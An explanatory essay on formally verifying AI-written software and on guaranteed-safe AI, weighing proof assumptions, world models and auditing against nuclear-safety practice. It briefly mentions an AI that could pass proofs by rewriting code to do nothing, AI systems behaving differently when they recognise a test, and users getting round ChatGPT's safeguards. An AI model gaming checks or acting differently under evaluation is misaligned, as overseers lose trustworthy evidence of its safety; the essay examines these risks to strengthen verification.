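In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and the verification firm Nethermind had formally verified all the core software components, called "chips", of its virtual machine. Gunton later wrote on an Ethereum Foundation site that the result established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. He listed known limitations and further gaps found since the announcement.

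### What the library proofs assume

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced the proofs for the 123 libraries. Each proof started from a "fuzz harness", a small test program that developers use to feed a library random bytes to try to make it crash. Software combined each library and its harness into one executable program for RISC-V processors and generated the theorem to be proved. Claude then wrote the proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the Rocq proof checker verified it.

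The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without memory errors or failed internal checks. This is a far stronger guarantee than any amount of random testing can give, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs. According to Lim and colleagues, the theorem depends on several assumptions.

| What the proof takes as given | When the guarantee would not apply |
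|---|---|
| The harness uses the library as other programs do | A program calls different functions, or the same ones in another order |
| The models of the processor and of Linux are accurate | The real hardware or operating system behaves differently |
| The program runs in a single thread | Several threads use the library at once |
| The proof checker and the computer running it work correctly | A fault leads the checker to accept an invalid proof |

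The harness is a very small world model, since it describes how the rest of the world will use the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong using an invented library that hands out data in pieces. Its code limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. The harness reads only once, so the mistake has no effect and the proof succeeds. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data will run 16 bytes past the end. The example shows that such a gap can exist, but not how often one hides a bug. Lim and colleagues do report finding new bugs when they tested real libraries with their broader harnesses. They have not proved those harnesses safe, which would be harder because each proof would have to cover call sequences of any length.

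An AI that writes both the code and the proof can also succeed by changing the code to make the proof easier. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version. It could in principle have rewritten a program to do nothing, so that the program never crashed. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change.

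In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People need to check only those 26,000 lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still hard to notice that something is missing from a text that long.

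Assumptions about the surroundings can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests that were meant to run without internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. A valid proof that an AI could do no harm from inside an isolated computer would not have shown that these tests were safe, because the computers were not isolated.

### What makes AI harder than a reactor

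A reactor has a fixed set of equipment, and its owner asks the regulator about one change at a time, but an AI agent can combine its tools in ways nobody has considered. With 50 possible actions at each step, there are about 100 quadrillion ten-step plans. A proof can cover them all at once, but only if the world model is right about every plan the AI might choose.

The world also reacts to an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record misleading. Attackers will look for another way in once the first is closed, whereas an earthquake does not become stronger because engineers have reinforced a building. An AI may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues think designers should assume that conditions will change,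 partly because powerful AI will create new situations.

This is a particular problem for world models learned from data. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what usually happens from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose drivers slow down in fog, and foggy days therefore have few fatal crashes. A model trained on crash records from those days might predict that fog is safe for a car that doesn't slow down. Zou adds that such models usually don't include operating limits and assumptions, which leaves auditors little to review.

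AI systems also lack a stable operating record. Data on a type of pump can build up over decades, but a developer might replace an AI system after a million actions without a serious failure, and the new system would start with no record. Combining the records of ten such versions would make the upper limit on the failure rate ten times lower, but it is hard to justify treating them as one system. Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions a partial answer, which is to reuse the same world model and specification with different AI systems. The record of the world model's errors could then keep growing, although a more capable AI may still find errors that earlier ones never encountered.

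### What makes AI easier

The most important advantage is probably that rival models take little effort to write. The Yucca Mountain earthquake study took four years, whereas an AI could quickly draft dozens of grid models, test them against past data and check whether a proposed repair is safe under every model that passes. For software, engineers can also run a model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, which Tolmach and Klaus recommend as an easy way to catch translation errors. Software engineers can generate as much validation data this way as they want, which seismologists will never be able to do.

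Adding models helps less if they tend to miss the same hazards, just as adding pumps helps less if the same fault can disable them all. If something in the models' common training data makes them all miss a hazard, adding more won't help. This is plausible, given that the Etcd model came from a paper's appendix. The models also have to be usable. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that an AI-written model can be correct and still be very hard to prove anything about, because details such as the direction in which it processes a list can make the proof much harder.

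Developers can also choose narrow uses. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but treating it as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. This is encouraging for simple models, but a certificate for rare accidents would need much stronger evidence, because the approximation had no proven error limit and a robot can win at table tennis while missing plenty of balls.

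Some assumptions can be monitored while the system runs. For example, a program can keep trying to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated computer and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Monitoring works less well for an assumption such as the independence of two power lines, which may look true until both fail together.

Refusing to act is often safe for an AI system, but rarely for an operator halfway through a reactor accident. If a verifier cannot approve a change to a program, the old version usually keeps working. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal also lets designers approve a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. But a self-driving car on a motorway cannot safely stop making decisions, and an electricity company that refused every repair would end up with worn-out lines. In such cases, refusing to act needs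 its own safety analysis.

### Auditing a model or auditing a judgment

To audit an AI's judgment, people set it test cases, try to trick it and check how its past decisions turned out. Keles points out that a failed test gives people something concrete and easy to check. Passing tests is weaker evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A formal model covers all cases at once, but a single mistake in its definitions can undermine the whole guarantee. Whether the AI's judgment or a formal model is easier to audit depends on the subject.

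| Subject | What the auditor of a formal model has to check | Easier than auditing the AI's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether the formal statement is the intended one | Much easier |
| Software with a clear purpose | How other programs and attackers can use it, and how the machine behaves | Usually |
| Electricity grids and similar systems | The physics, the rare hazards and the shared causes of failure | For the physics, but not for missing hazards |
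| Advice, negotiation and care | How people will respond and what counts as harm | Probably not |

Mathematics is the clearest case. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a Lean-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks. A comparison program confirmed that the theorem they proved matched the statement other people had written for Lean's mathematical library. People can therefore accept the result without assessing Claude's mathematical judgment.

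Software comes next, provided that its verifiers state exactly what they have proved. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that he has learned to resist simplifying such claims for a wider audience, and that his company, Cryspen, has begun revising its documentation accordingly. Software is harder to verify the closer it is to the user. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and the user interface to its seat, because engineers can define what it means for an engine to work but have no formula for a comfortable seat.

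For an electricity grid, an auditor can compare the model's equations for current and heat with measurements, and would learn far more from this than from asking an AI why it prefers one repair schedule. Checking the list of hazards is harder. Like the reviewer of a PRA, the auditor can question whatever is in the model but has to think of missing hazards unaided. Tests of the AI might reveal a hazard that the modellers forgot, so a grid company would have good reason to pay for audits of both the model and the AI.

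The advantage mostly disappears when the outcome depends on particular people. Certifying an AI that gives medical advice would require a model of which patients will follow the advice, misunderstand it or leave out a symptom, and a definition of harm precise enough for a proof. The Halden analysts struggled to predict the behavior of even trained crews following written procedures. Doctors can judge the advice by reading it and tracking what happens to the patients, without first agreeing on a mathematical model of how patients behave.
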